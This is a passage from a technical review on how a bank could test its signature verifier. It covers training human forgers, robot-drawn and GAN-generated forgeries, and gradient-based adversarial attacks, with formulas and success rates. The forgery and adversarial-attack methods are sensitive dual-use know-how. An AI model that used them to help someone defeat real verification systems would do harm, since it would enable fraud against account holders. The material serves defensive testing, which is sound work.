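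Enrolling 12 references from three sessions instead of four from one session cut the online verifier's EER by 59% to 69%, depending on the level, and made levels 2 to 4 about equally hard for it. A bank that stores only a few signatures from a single visit should therefore test its verifier with references collected in the same way, or it will underestimate what forgers can do.

*An assessment of dynamic signature forgery creation methodology and accuracy* (Belem de Oliveira and Guest, 2015) describes a University of Kent study of forgers who get feedback. Nine people enrolled in a commercial online verifier, and ten others sorted the enrolled signatures into simple, medium and complex. Fifteen forgers then studied a signature on paper for as long as they liked and tried to copy it up to five times. After each attempt, the verifier displayed a score from 0 to 100. Each forger copied one signature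 of each type at normal size and another at twice its normal size or more.

The forgers usually improved on simple signatures, where an enlarged image often helped too. On medium signatures, their average scores stayed flat, and they did better with the normal-sized image. Their scores on complex signatures were lower and changed irregularly, as if the forgers were using trial and error. Signatures with less ink were generally easier to forge. Forgers can't tell from a score alone what to change, which may be why seeing their scores helped mostly with simple signatures.

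Most attempts scored below 80, and Belem de Oliveira and Guest take this as a sign that the verifier resists unskilled forgers. But they don't report how many genuine signatures would also score below 80, so it isn't clear that a bank could use that threshold.

### Judging the quality of a forgery

A tester who recruits new forgers needs to know whether they are skilled, and asking staff to look at the forgeries is a poor way to find out. *Forgery Quality and Its Implications for Behavioral Biometric Security* (Ballard, Lopresti and Monrose, 2007), the journal version of the 2006 work, found that most people are relatively poor judges of whether handwriting is authentic.

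In *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners*, laypeople accepted 6.47% of the signatures that weren't genuine and rejected 26.1% of those that were, compared with 0.49% and 7.05% for professional document examiners. Studies like this may understate laypeople's error rates. Durina and Caligiuri point out that earlier studies used handwriting from very different writers, which probably made the task easier.

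People are bad at recognising even their own signatures. In *Self-identification of electronically scanned signatures (ESS) and digitally constructed signatures (DCS)*, 100 participants correctly identified 56.2% of their genuine signatures and 59.3% of the imitations, where guessing would give about 50%. The imitations were constructed digitally rather than forged by hand, so the result is weak evidence about forgers' skill. But it suggests that the clerk who checks the bank's cheques after three refusals may be a weaker safeguard than the bank assumes.

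A numerical measure is more consistent. *On measuring forgery quality in online signatures* (2012) adapts an earlier measure called Personal Entropy and tests it on static, dynamic and professional forgeries from four databases. The measure was effective when compared with the results of three verifiers of different types. More simply, the bank could score every batch of forgeries with a second verifier that it never changes. If the main verifier's FAR fell from 5% to 2% after an update, the bank could use those scores to check whether the new forgeries were just worse.

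### A protocol for the bank

The experiments suggest a procedure for the bank, although nobody has tested it as a whole. Finding good forgers takes most of the time. The three rounds of the 2006 experiment took about an hour, an hour and a half, and two hours per person. Volunteers spent roughly 140 hours in total, and the nine trained forgers account for only 18 of them. The bank could start with 40 people and ask each to forge ten signatures from still images. It would keep the eight whose forgeries the verifier scored highest and have them copy different signatures in the final test.

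The forgers need a reason to try. Ballard and colleagues offered snacks, gift certificates and prizes for the best forgers. The bank could pay a fixed fee plus a bonus for every forgery that the verifier accepts, since an attacker profits only from success. The right size for the bonus is unclear. Different cash rewards made no significant difference to the laypeople in *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners*, but those participants were judging signatures rather than forging them.

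The bank should recruit volunteers as targets and collect about ten signatures from each over several visits. It would enrol some of these as references, give one to the forger, and keep the rest to measure how many genuine signatures the verifier rejects. The signature given to the forger should not be among the references unless the threat model includes an attacker who has stolen them.

The categories of cursive, block and mixed writing don't suit signatures very well, so the bank could match forgers to targets through short trials with legible names, scrawls and elaborate signatures. Each forger would then copy some signatures that suit them and some that the bank picks at random. The bank should report the two groups separately. If the verifier accepts 16 of 80 forgeries of well-matched signatures and 2 of 40 of the random ones, the combined rate is 15%, but the rate is 20% for an attacker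 who chooses victims whose signatures suit them and 5% for one who uses whatever chequebook they can get.

During practice, forgers should get the same feedback as the attacker they represent. The practised forger can compare a forgery with the original by eye, or overlay the two on a computer. An insider's accomplice could also see how a copy of the verifier scores each forgery, so the bank should train a separate group for that case. Forgers should make some forgeries before training and some after, on different targets of similar difficulty, so that the bank can measure the effect of the training.

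More practice doesn't always improve an imitation. *Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)* (2020) describes an experiment by Mjaaland and colleagues in which seven people learned to imitate another person's walk. Six trained for more than an hour and one for six weeks. They found numerical feedback more useful than video, but said that too much training made their walk mechanical. *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication* (2023) reports that none of them got past the system. The body limits how a person walks in ways that may not apply to writing, but a forger who rehearses every stroke could also lose the signature's natural rhythm.

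The bank should therefore measure forgeries after each practice session and decide in advance when to stop, for example after three sessions without improvement or when the forger has used the weeks the threat model allows. It should test the forgeries from each forger's best session on fresh targets. If the forgers are still improving when time runs out, the bank should report that with the result.

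The test teaches strangers to forge volunteers' signatures, which puts the volunteers at risk. Belem de Oliveira and Guest obtained ethical approval and used signatures from people who had consented. The bank should explain the risk in plain terms, let people withdraw, and keep names and account details away from the forgers. It should also collect every practice sheet, encrypt the recordings and set a date for deleting them. Its lawyers should check which data-protection rules apply. Uneasy volunteers could invent a signature and practise it for a few weeks, as participants in a 2004 competition did. An invented signature is safer to share, but its owner will probably write it less consistently than a real one.

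## Testing with computer-generated and robot-written forgeries

Training people to forge is slow, but a program can produce thousands of forgeries in a few hours at little extra cost. The tester can then rerun the same set after every update to the verifier.

A disadvantage of computer-generated forgeries is that the program's designer decides what counts as a forgery. *SynSig2Vec* (2019) describes an online verifier that learns from synthetic signatures. A program models each stroke of a genuine signature as a burst of pen speed, then changes the strokes at random. The result counts as genuine if one of the stroke's parameters changes by up to about 8%, and as a skilled forgery if the same parameter changes by roughly 12% to 21%. These forgeries can be useful in training, but a test that used them would mainly measure whether the verifier notices that much distortion, and a real forger's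 mistakes may look quite different.

### Joining fragments of the target's writing

Besides training human forgers in 2006, Ballard and colleagues built a program that forges a phrase the attacker has never seen the target write. It uses tablet recordings of the target writing other phrases and recordings of people with a similar writing style.

The program picks fragments of the target's writing that together spell the phrase, with some preference for longer ones. It joins them using statistics from the other writers, such as the typical gap and pause between two particular letters and how often people connect those letters. It also delays the dots and crosses in joined-up writing until the next time the pen lifts, as a cursive writer would.

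The program could draw on 15 of the target's phrases for each forgery and used an average of 6.67. The fragments averaged 1.64 characters and never exceeded four. The researchers generated up to 25 forgeries of each phrase by each person. The equal error rate (EER) was 27.4%, compared with 20.6% for the trained human forgers. If anything, the comparison favours the humans, who submitted only their best attempts and mostly copied people whose writing was easy to forge, whereas the researchers used the program to forge everyone's writing and did not select its best forgeries.

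The program's advantage probably comes from the target's own timing, which each fragment already contains and which human forgers struggled to copy. The researchers had also tuned the verifier to catch human forgers, and a program may not make the same mistakes.

The attack requires recordings of the pen's movement, for instance from a stolen tablet. Someone also has to mark which part of each recording belongs to which letter, which took about 30 seconds for a phrase in block letters and 90 seconds for a cursive one. The target must have written the same letters elsewhere, and a stylised signature may contain no recognisable letters.

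### Two robots and a neural network

Jordan Bird tested machine-made signatures on an offline verifier in *Robotic and Generative Adversarial Attacks in Offline Writer-independent Signature Verification*. The verifier, a neural network that Bird trained on CEDAR, classified images as genuine or forged with 87.12% accuracy. It judged each image without comparing it with the target's reference signatures. Its other published scores imply that it accepted between 11% and 15% of human forgeries, depending on which class the scores describe.

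Bird used two inexpensive drawing machines, a robotic arm called Line-us and a plotter called iDraw 2.0. Each copied the same 25 signatures with a pen on paper, and Bird scanned the results.

The other attack used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Bird used a conditional GAN, whose generator also receives a label, in this case "genuine" or "forged". Bird generated images with the "genuine" label, but not of any particular person's signature. Some contained what looked like letters, but Bird describes the output as generalised clouds of pixels. An attacker couldn't use such an image to pass as a chosen customer at a bank that compares signatures with references.

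As a defence, Bird made 25 more forgeries with each machine and with the GAN, labelled them as forgeries and briefly retrained the verifier on them.

| Attack | Accepted before retraining | Accepted after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Line-us arm | 6 of 25 (24%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| iDraw plotter | 8 of 25 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| GAN, small set | 10 of 25 (40%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |
| GAN, large set | 297 of 1,000 (29.7%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

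The robots' results are less striking as counts than as percentages. If the verifier had accepted robot forgeries at the same rate as human ones, it would have accepted three or four of 25. It accepted only a few more than that, and samples this small leave a wide margin of error.

Bird calls the retraining a successful defence, but the retest used the same two machines and the same GAN, so it doesn't show that the verifier would resist an attacker who used a different plotter or generator. The verifier may have learned the quirks of these forgeries, much as SigNet seems to have learned the habits of the GPDS forgers. Bird also doesn't report how many genuine signatures the retrained verifier rejected, so the improvement could have come from rejecting more signatures of every kind.

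### Retraining against one generator and testing with another

*Deep Generative Attacks and Countermeasures for Data-Driven Offline Signature Verification* (Ngo, Kumar and Cao, 2023) reports a larger study that partly fills both gaps. The study combined three neural networks with three datasets (CEDAR and collections of Bengali and Hindi signatures) to make nine verification systems. Each system had a separate classifier for every person, trained on two-thirds of that person's genuine signatures and two-thirds of the forgeries of them, although a bank would rarely have forgeries to train on.

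The researchers generated images from human forgeries with a GAN and with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They also submitted images of random black and white pixels.

They then retrained the systems on random pixels, GAN images or VAE images. For the VAE retraining, they chose images that looked very different from the human forgeries they came from. The table gives the lowest and highest false acceptance rates (FARs) across the nine systems.

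| Attack | Original systems | Retrained on random pixels | Retrained on GAN images | Retrained on unlike VAE images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human forgeries | 0–5.68% | 0–4.32% | 0–3.94% | 0–4.09% |
| Random pixels | 30.50–61.64% | 0–14.46% | 0% | 0% |
| GAN images | 21.05–39.32% | 6.82–19.76% | 0–0.10% | 0.08–0.99% |
| Ordinary VAE images | 1.12–24.75% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Unlike VAE images | Not given | 0.30–9.17% | 0–0.18% | 0–0.08% |

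According to the study's abstract, synthetic signatures raised FARs to between 19.12% and 61.64%. The 61.64% comes from random pixels, which do not look like signatures. The range also leaves out the ordinary VAE images on the Bengali and Hindi datasets, which had FARs between 1% and 4%, close to the rate for human forgeries.

The verifiers most often accepted the images that looked least like signatures. Ngo and colleagues measured how similar each generated image was to the human forgery it came from, on a scale from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). GAN images averaged about 0.11 on all three datasets. Ordinary VAE images averaged about 0.94 on the Bengali and Hindi datasets and 0.51 on CEDAR, where the verifiers accepted far more of them. Across the tests, similarity and FAR had a correlation of −0.86.

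Random pixels had the highest FARs of all, perhaps because each classifier had only learned to separate one person's genuine signatures from forgeries of them, so its answer on anything else was close to arbitrary. This seems more likely than the researchers' suggestion that images far from the forgeries are closer to the genuine signatures, since random pixels resemble neither.

The finding still matters to a bank whose app accepts files without anyone looking at them. An attacker who could inject an image of random pixels wouldn't need to know anything about the customer. But this is a different problem from forgery, and checking that the image contains a signature might solve it.

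The retraining results are more informative than Bird's because the researchers also tested the retrained systems on some attacks not used in retraining. Systems retrained on random pixels still accepted 7% to 20% of GAN images, so that defence only partly carried over. Retraining on GAN images worked almost as well against dissimilar VAE images as against the GAN's own, and the systems rejected about the same share of genuine signatures as before.

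However, the attacks that retraining stopped all used images that looked little like signatures. Retraining hardly changed the average FAR for human forgeries, which fell from 2.3% to 2.0% with either generator. The researchers don't report how the retrained systems handled the ordinary VAE images, which were the closest to real forgeries. The bank therefore couldn't conclude from this study that retraining on generated images would stop someone who imitates a customer's signature well.

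### Imitation from one or a few samples

Newer generators can imitate a particular person's handwriting. *Spatio-Temporal Handwriting Imitation* (Mayr, Stumpf and colleagues, 2020) estimated the pen's movement from an image of someone's handwriting and used it to generate new text in the same style, which partly fooled a system that identifies writers. More recent programs such as *SpiS-GAN* (2026) need only one handwritten word. SpiS-GAN can also choose a style at random, which might let testers invent writers instead of putting volunteers' handwriting at risk.

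Many of the newer generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. *InkShield* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well three generators imitate handwriting. The study generated 80 English words in the style of each of 161 people, then used two neural networks to match each word to the most similar of the 161 writers. The table shows how often each network picked the person the generator was imitating.

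| Source of the words | Samples of the target's writing | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | None | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| DiffusionPen | 5 | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| CONSTANT | 1 | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| One-DM | 1 | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| The person's real writing | Not applicable | 79.8% | 65.2% |

One-DM's imitations matched the right person about 20 times as often as guessing would, but far less often than real writing did. DiffusionPen did worse than One-DM, even though it used five writing samples and One-DM used only one. These match rates aren't false acceptance rates, because a verifier doesn't rank writers. It could accept an imitation that resembles another person's writing more closely, or reject one that matches the right person best.

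Xiong and colleagues ran this test to evaluate their defence, InkShield, a program that faintly alters the edges of the pen strokes in an image of someone's handwriting before that person publishes it, so that generators copy the style less well. They designed the changes using the generator One-DM. InkShield removed 83% to 88% of the matches above chance with One-DM, but only 28% to 39% with the other two generators. Bird's retest couldn't have revealed this kind of drop because it didn't include a new generator.

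Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AuthSig*, point out that handwriting generators usually learn from words with known text and a consistent style, but signature datasets often have no text labels and people's signatures vary a lot. Their diffusion model therefore separates what stays the same across a person's signatures, such as the structure of the characters, from what varies each time. They trained it on signatures from 120 people in GPDS and kept another 30 people for evaluation.

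AuthSig, which is meant to protect signatures, generates a new version of the signer's own signature for each document and hides a 48-bit code in small variations of style, so that a recipient can detect when someone has reused the image elsewhere. On a measure of the distance between genuine and generated handwriting, the full model, which used both kinds of information, scored 0.20, compared with about 1.79 for versions that used only one. But Zhang and colleagues did not test the signatures against a verifier, so the low distance is not evidence of a high FAR.

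In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested several publicly available image generators and found that they reproduced a document's general appearance but not the structural and forensic details of an authentic one. He concludes that people may be overestimating the risk of such forgeries. A signature is much simpler than an identity card, so his conclusion may not apply to an offline verifier that receives only a small image of the ink.

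### Submitting a file, a printout or a pen drawing

A generated signature can reach a verifier as a digital file, as a printout that someone scans or photographs, or as ink that a machine puts on paper with a pen. Reports of "AI-generated forgeries" often don't distinguish between these. In *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a survey of attacks on identity documents, Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026) treat physical presentation, digital injection and generative synthesis as parts of one threat model, but note that they cause different kinds of failure.

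| Test | What an acceptance demonstrates | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Generated image submitted as a file | The verifier accepts those pixels | Whether an attacker can inject a file |
| Generated image printed, then scanned or photographed | The forgery still works after printing and capture | Whether a printed signature would fool a person holding the paper |
| Signature drawn by a machine with a pen | The forgery still works as ink on paper | Whether pen pressure or other traces would give the machine away |

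Ngo and colleagues' images and Bird's GAN images were digital files, while Bird's robots drew on paper, so Bird's 29.7% for the GAN and 32% for the iDraw plotter measure different attacks. The robots also copied existing signatures, so the robot tests measured whether a machine can reproduce a known shape rather than invent a convincing new one.

More people can carry out an attack if a computer-generated forgery can be transferred to paper. *Reversing the Irreversible* (2024), a survey of programs that reconstruct biometric samples, notes that such programs could turn attacks on a system's software into attacks on its sensor, which are generally a greater threat. An attacker who couldn't modify the bank's app could then print the forgery and photograph it like any other cheque.

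Neither Bird nor Ngo and colleagues printed their generated images to see whether the verifier would still accept them. Zhang and colleagues used a method in their tests of AuthSig that could be adapted for this. They printed 205 generated signatures on two printers, captured them with a scanner and three phones, and repeated each combination three times. They could still correctly read between 96.6% and 98.8% of the code hidden in the signatures. Small details of a generated signature can therefore survive printing, but they had trained AuthSig to withstand distortion, and an ordinary forgery might lose more.

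The bank could take 200 generated imitations of volunteers' signatures and submit each one as a file, a photographed printout and a pen drawing. Suppose the verifier accepts 50 of the files (25%), 30 of the printouts (15%) and 12 of the drawings (6%). The 25% rate applies to the technical outsider, who can inject files, and the other two rates apply to attackers who have to photograph a cheque. Files may not always do best, since printing could also blur away flaws that would have led the verifier to reject a forgery.

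The bank would also need to put genuine signatures through the same process. If the verifier normally rejects 5% of genuine signatures but rejects 20% after the bank prints and photographs them, some of the fall from 25% to 15% probably comes from the printing. An attacker with a better printer might then do better than the forgeries in the test. Similarly, if the verifier rejects most of the machine's copies of genuine signatures, the low figure for pen drawings is weak evidence about the quality of the generated images.

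Pen drawings also leave evidence that a verifier may never receive. *Distinguishing Characteristics of Robotic Writing* (Dumitra, Guzowski and colleagues, 2018) describes how document examiners from the New York police laboratory compared robot-written samples with the real handwriting of six people. The robots pressed evenly and formed letters so similar that they matched when laid over each other. In the 2019 journal version, four examiners could tell robotic writing from human writing. These were trained specialists looking at longer documents, so a bank clerk looking at a photograph of one signature would have much less evidence to use.

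Bird's verifier had even less information, because Bird converted every image to pure black and white, which removes differences in how dark the ink is. The bank could test whether keeping shades of grey helps its verifier reject machine-drawn signatures. It could also compare each new signature with those on the customer's earlier cheques and flag any that match too closely, because people rarely sign exactly the same way twice.

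## Testing with images altered to fool the model

An attacker who knows how the verifier computes its score can change the pixels of an existing image to raise that score. Unlike computer-generated and robot-drawn forgeries, which imitate the target's writing, these changes don't have to look like handwriting, as long as they are too faint to notice. Of the attackers on the bank's list, the technical outsider could compute these altered images, called adversarial examples, on a substitute model, and the insider could use a copy of the real one.

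### Computing the changes

In their 2019 study, Hafemann and colleagues attacked images of 150 × 220 pixels. A program reads each image as a list of 33,000 numbers from 0 (blank paper) to 255, with higher numbers for darker ink. The attack starts with a forgery that the verifier rejects and calculates the gradient of the model's loss J with respect to every pixel. The loss is high when the model gives the wrong answer. Since the right answer here is "forgery", changes that raise the loss push the verifier towards accepting the signature.

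The fast gradient method (FGM) changes the whole image in one step:

X̃ = X + ε ∇J(X, y) / ‖∇J(X, y)‖₂.

X is the original image, y is the right answer and X̃ is the altered image. ∇J is the gradient, and the double bars stand for its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The gradient is divided by its length so that ε sets the total size of the change. Suppose an image had only three pixels and a gradient of (3, 0, −4). The length is 5, so with ε = 10 the attack would add 6 to the first pixel, leave the second unchanged and subtract 8 from the third. The program then changes any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 255 to 255.

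One large step often misses, because the gradient is only accurate for small changes. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published an attack in 2017 that takes many small steps and looks for the smallest change that fools the model. It minimises

‖δ‖₂ + c f(X + δ),

where δ is the change to the image. The first term keeps the change small, and the second is high until the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The number c sets the balance between them, and the attack searches for the smallest c that still works. For a model that chooses between several classes,

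f(X) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(X) − Zₜ(X), −κ).

Zᵢ is the model's raw score for class i, and t is the class the attacker wants. The value of f falls as t's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and stops falling once t leads by κ. A higher κ therefore makes the model more confident in its mistake but requires a larger change to the image. The attack scales pixel values to between 0 and 1 and writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1). It then adjusts w instead of the pixel, which keeps the pixel in range whatever the value of w.

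A verifier compares one score s with a threshold T instead of choosing among several classes. A tester could use f(X) = max(T − s(X), −κ), which falls as the score rises until the score is κ above the threshold.

### Classifiers and similarity scores

How much the attacker needs to know about the target depends on how the verifier computes its score. In a writer-dependent verifier with a linear support vector machine (SVM), the score is

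s = wᵀφ(X) + b.

Here φ(X) is the list of features that the network extracts from the submitted image, and w and b are the weights and offset that the SVM learned from the target's references. The attacker can work backwards from the score through the features to the pixels. The references don't appear in the formula. An attacker who doesn't have w and b can estimate them by training another SVM on other signatures by the target.

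A Siamese network's score is the distance D between a reference and the submitted signature. To get a forgery accepted, the attacker has to reduce D below the threshold. The changes that achieve this depend on the reference, so the attacker needs that reference or a good substitute.

The attacks below all alter images. An attack on an online verifier would have to alter the pen's recorded path or timing. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) reports that research on attacking programs that read online handwriting is very limited.

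### Forcing a rejection and forcing an acceptance

Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira's 2019 experiments are still the most detailed comparison of these attacks on signatures. The researchers used MCYT-75, CEDAR, a 160-person part of GPDS and a Brazilian dataset, and trained an SVM for each person with five reference signatures. Some SVMs used SigNet's features, and others used CLBP, an older, hand-designed method that describes an image by comparing each pixel with its eight neighbours. The SigNet verifiers had equal error rates (EERs) of 5% to 12% on skilled forgeries, and the CLBP verifiers had EERs of 20% to 28%.

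CLBP has no useful gradient, because its comparisons switch abruptly between results. Hafemann and colleagues therefore added two attacks that work without gradients. Simulated annealing tries random changes and mostly keeps those that move the score toward the result the attacker wants. The decision-based attack starts with an image the model already misclassifies and moves it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified.

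For each targeted person, the researchers altered one genuine signature, one skilled forgery and one random forgery, choosing only images that all the verifiers had classified correctly. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when the attacker had perfect knowledge. The percentages are based on a little over 170 images of each kind.

| Verifier | Attack | Genuine signature rejected | Skilled forgery accepted | Random forgery accepted |
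|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigNet, linear SVM | FGM | 99.42% | 28.90% | 1.15% |
| SigNet, linear SVM | Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 99.42% | 96.55% |
| SigNet, linear SVM | Annealing | 98.83% | 2.31% | 0% |
| SigNet, linear SVM | Decision-based | 100% | 3.47% | 0% |
| CLBP, linear SVM | Annealing | 63.16% | 38.73% | 37.36% |
| CLBP, linear SVM | Decision-based | 80.70% | 46.24% | 45.98% |
| CLBP, curved boundary | Annealing or decision-based | 100% | 0% | 0% |

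Every attack on SigNet could get genuine signatures rejected, but only the Carlini and Wagner attack could reliably get forgeries accepted. This is probably because many different changes can make a genuine signature fail, while a forgery has to acquire the features of one particular person's signatures. The difference is most extreme for the CLBP verifier with a curved boundary. Its score is high only close to the target's references, so random changes easily move a genuine signature out of that region but hardly ever move a forgery into it.

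Getting a forgery accepted also required larger changes to the image. Hafemann and colleagues measured the changes by root mean square error (RMSE), a kind of average change per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. Against SigNet with a linear SVM, the Carlini and Wagner attack needed an RMSE of 1.35 to get a genuine signature rejected, 3.19 to get a skilled forgery accepted and 6.07 to get a random forgery accepted. Some of the forgeries had visible noise, which might alert a clerk.

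They compare this with an RMSE of 0.004 for photographs of objects, which would make signatures about a thousand times harder to alter. But Carlini and Wagner's method scales pixels to between 0 and 1. If the 0.004 is on that scale, it equals about 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, and forgeries then needed only three to six times as much change as photographs.

The experiment left out forgeries that the verifier would have accepted unaltered, so the success rates in the table aren't false acceptance rates (FARs). The bank's verifier already accepts 5% of skilled forgeries. If an attack worked on 71.68% of the rest, the FAR would be about 73%, assuming that the alterations don't make the verifier reject any of the forgeries it already accepts.

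### Why attacks failed to transfer

The Carlini and Wagner attack had a success rate of 71.68% with a substitute SVM and 2.30% with a substitute network as well. The table gives results for SigNet with a linear SVM.

| What the attacker had | Skilled forgery accepted, Carlini and Wagner | Skilled forgery accepted, FGM | Genuine signature rejected, Carlini and Wagner | Genuine signature rejected, FGM |
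|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (PK) | 99.42% | 28.90% | 100% | 99.42% |
| The real network, a substitute SVM (LK1) | 71.68% | 22.54% | 80.12% | 97.08% |
| A substitute network and SVM (LK2) | 2.30% | 2.30% | 6.90% | 60.34% |

The 2.30% represents about four forgeries. No attack of any kind got a random forgery accepted using a substitute network.

For the LK2 test, Hafemann and colleagues trained the verifier's network on people numbered 350 to 614 in GPDS and the attacker's on people numbered 615 to 881. The smaller training set didn't make the verifier harder to attack. The Carlini and Wagner attack still succeeded every time when the attacker had perfect knowledge, and 66.67% of the time when the attacker used a substitute SVM.

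A network only has to find features that separate the people it was trained on, and many different sets of features could do that. Two networks may give the same results on ordinary signatures but quite different results on artificial patterns of pixels. The Carlini and Wagner attack is especially likely to exploit quirks of the substitute, since it makes the smallest change that fools that model. FGM changed genuine signatures about three times as much, and the real verifier rejected 60.34% of them. Larger changes didn't help forgeries pass in the same way, presumably because a change in slightly the wrong direction can still stop a genuine signature from matching but won't make a forgery resemble the target's signature.

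In earlier work on object recognition, attacks transferred well between networks trained on different pictures of the same kinds of object. Hafemann and colleagues conclude that attacks failed to transfer between their signature networks because the networks were trained on signatures by different people. This is plausible, but a more direct test would add a third network, trained on other signatures by the same people as the verifier's network. If attacks computed on that network also failed against the verifier, the cause would be retraining in general rather than the difference in people.

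The 2.30% also comes from an attack that wasn't designed to transfer. Hafemann and colleagues set κ to 1. A higher value would have pushed forgeries further past the substitute's threshold, and more of them might then have stayed above the real model's threshold. *DR-SigAttack*, a later preprint, describes an attack that fine-tunes the substitute to focus on the stroke details that distinguish writers. It reports strong transfer on CEDAR, on a synthetic version of GPDS and on BHSig260, a set of Bengali and Hindi signatures. Those results would contradict the 2019 finding only if the substitute was trained on different people's signatures and the attacks got forgeries accepted, since forced rejections already transferred in 2019.

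The LK1 rate of 71.68% is the closer guide for the bank if it downloaded a published feature extractor, while the LK2 rate is closer if it trained its own network on signatures that outsiders don't have. A tester should therefore ask the supplier whether other customers use the same network and, if possible, train several substitutes, since one weak substitute could make the verifier look safer than it is.

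### An attack designed for Siamese networks

In *A White-Box False Positive Adversarial Attack Method*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked the other SigNet, the Siamese network by Dey and colleagues. Their attack starts from a skilled forgery and leaves the reference unchanged. Its main loss is

L = D / τ if D > τ, and 0 otherwise,

where τ is the distance below which the verifier accepts. On CEDAR, τ was 0.0314, so a forgery at a distance of 0.0628 has a loss of 2. The loss drops to zero as soon as the verifier would accept the forgery.

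The attack adds three penalties to this loss. The first is for changing the forgery too much, and the second is for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The third comes from style transfer, a technique for redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting. It penalises differences in which features tend to occur together in the two signatures, so that the forgery's strokes look more like the target's. The program adjusts the forgery's pixels 50 times to reduce the total loss.

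Guo and colleagues tested only pairs that the verifier had originally judged correctly. The attack succeeded on 99.71% of 1,380 pairs from CEDAR and 82.93% of 9,433 pairs of Bengali signatures. Without style transfer, the rates were 92.32% and 65.02%. The CEDAR pairs come from only five people, so the 99.71% is less certain than it would be with 1,380 independent pairs.

They also tried six standard attacks, including FGM's close relative FGSM and the Carlini and Wagner attack. All six could force rejections, in many cases every time, but none in its standard form got a forgery accepted. The researchers attribute this failure to noise in the blank background, which makes the whole image look wrong. However, one of the attacks did no better when they restricted its changes to the strokes.

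A result of exactly zero is suspicious in a white-box test. The six standard attacks had access to the same network as the new attack, which succeeded almost every time on CEDAR, and the Carlini and Wagner attack had worked very well against Hafemann and colleagues' verifier. The standard attacks may have needed different settings or a different loss to work on a Siamese network. A tester who used only those six would have reported that the verifier couldn't be fooled into accepting forgeries, the mistake Uesato and colleagues warned about.

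The new attack also moves the forgery towards the same genuine image that the verifier then uses for comparison, an advantage few outsiders would have. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may not have a clear, high-quality example of the target's signature. Even an attacker who has one, perhaps from an old cheque, may not know which signatures the bank stored. Because the main loss stops at the threshold, many altered forgeries may only just pass, and might fail against a different reference. The bank could check this by giving the attack one signature from each volunteer and enrolling others from the same volunteer.

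### Hiding the changes in the ink

Random specks on blank paper are easy to see and easy to remove. In *Adversarial Ink*, Beerens and Higham (2023) avoid them by limiting each pixel's change to a fraction of its original value,

|δᵢ| ≤ ε xᵢ.

A blank pixel has the value 0, so the attack can't change it. The attack makes inked pixels slightly lighter or darker, which the researchers compare to a blotchy pen or uneven pressure. They mention signatures as a possible target, but tested the method on handwritten digits.

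Li, Li and colleagues (2021) used altered images to attack signature verification in *Black-box Attack against Handwritten Signature Verification with Region-restricted Adversarial Perturbations*. Their attack doesn't need the model's parameters or gradients. It places changes on the strokes and repeatedly adjusts their positions and strength, so it depends on how many submissions the attacker can make. They describe the changes as almost invisible and report a success rate of 92.1% against a leading verifier of the time.

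In the 2019 study, attacks without gradients got at most 3.47% of forgeries past SigNet but got nearly all genuine signatures rejected. The 92.1% success rate would therefore be alarming if it referred to accepted forgeries, but unremarkable for forced rejections. A success rate that combines the two goals, or doesn't specify one, can't be used to estimate the bank's FAR.

### What an accuracy of 50% means

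The same problem affects a more recent result. In *Beyond Decision Boundaries*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack verifiers that compare pairs of images, including Dey and colleagues' SigNet and a related system, SigScatNet. They train a neural network to produce the changes instead of computing them separately for each image. Once trained, the network can alter a new image almost instantly.

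The generator learns by altering both images in a pair and observing the change Δℓ in the verifier's similarity score. It tries to minimise the average of

α(y) Δℓ,

where α is 1 for two images by the same person and −1 for two images by different people. This rewards it for making matching pairs less similar and other pairs more similar. No pixel may change by more than 16 on the scale of 0 to 255, and there is also a limit on the total change.

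| Verifier | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SigNet | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| SigScatNet | 0.982 | 0.324 |
| A DenseNet model for CEDAR | 0.970 | 0.501 |

These results do not include a FAR. If a test has equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, then

accuracy = 1 − (FAR + FRR) / 2,

where FRR is the false rejection rate. An accuracy of 0.500 means that FAR and FRR add up to 100%, which leaves every possible FAR open. Suppose the bank tested 100 genuine signatures and 100 forgeries.

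| What the verifier does | Genuine signatures accepted | Forgeries accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.500 |
| Guesses at random | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.500 |
| Accepts everything | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.500 |

In the first case the attack would shut down the cheque service but let no forger in, while in the last it would let in every forger. SigScatNet's 0.324 is more informative because it means the two error rates must add up to about 135%, and since the FRR can't exceed 100%, the FAR must be at least 35%. Both calculations assume equal numbers of each kind of pair, which Zhao and colleagues state only for their other dataset, of marks on ballot papers.

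The results for ballot marks suggest that false rejections were again easier to cause than false acceptances. The average similarity score of matching pairs fell by 12.5, while that of non-matching pairs rose by only 2.7. If signatures behave the same way, much of SigNet's loss of accuracy may come from rejecting genuine signatures.

The experiment also gives the attacker access to the model's gradients. Zhao and colleagues call the final stage a black-box attack because the finished generator doesn't use the gradients, but training it required them throughout. When they computed attacks on a substitute model, accuracy on ballot marks fell only from 95.4% to 73.6%, whereas the generator reduced it to 38.6%.

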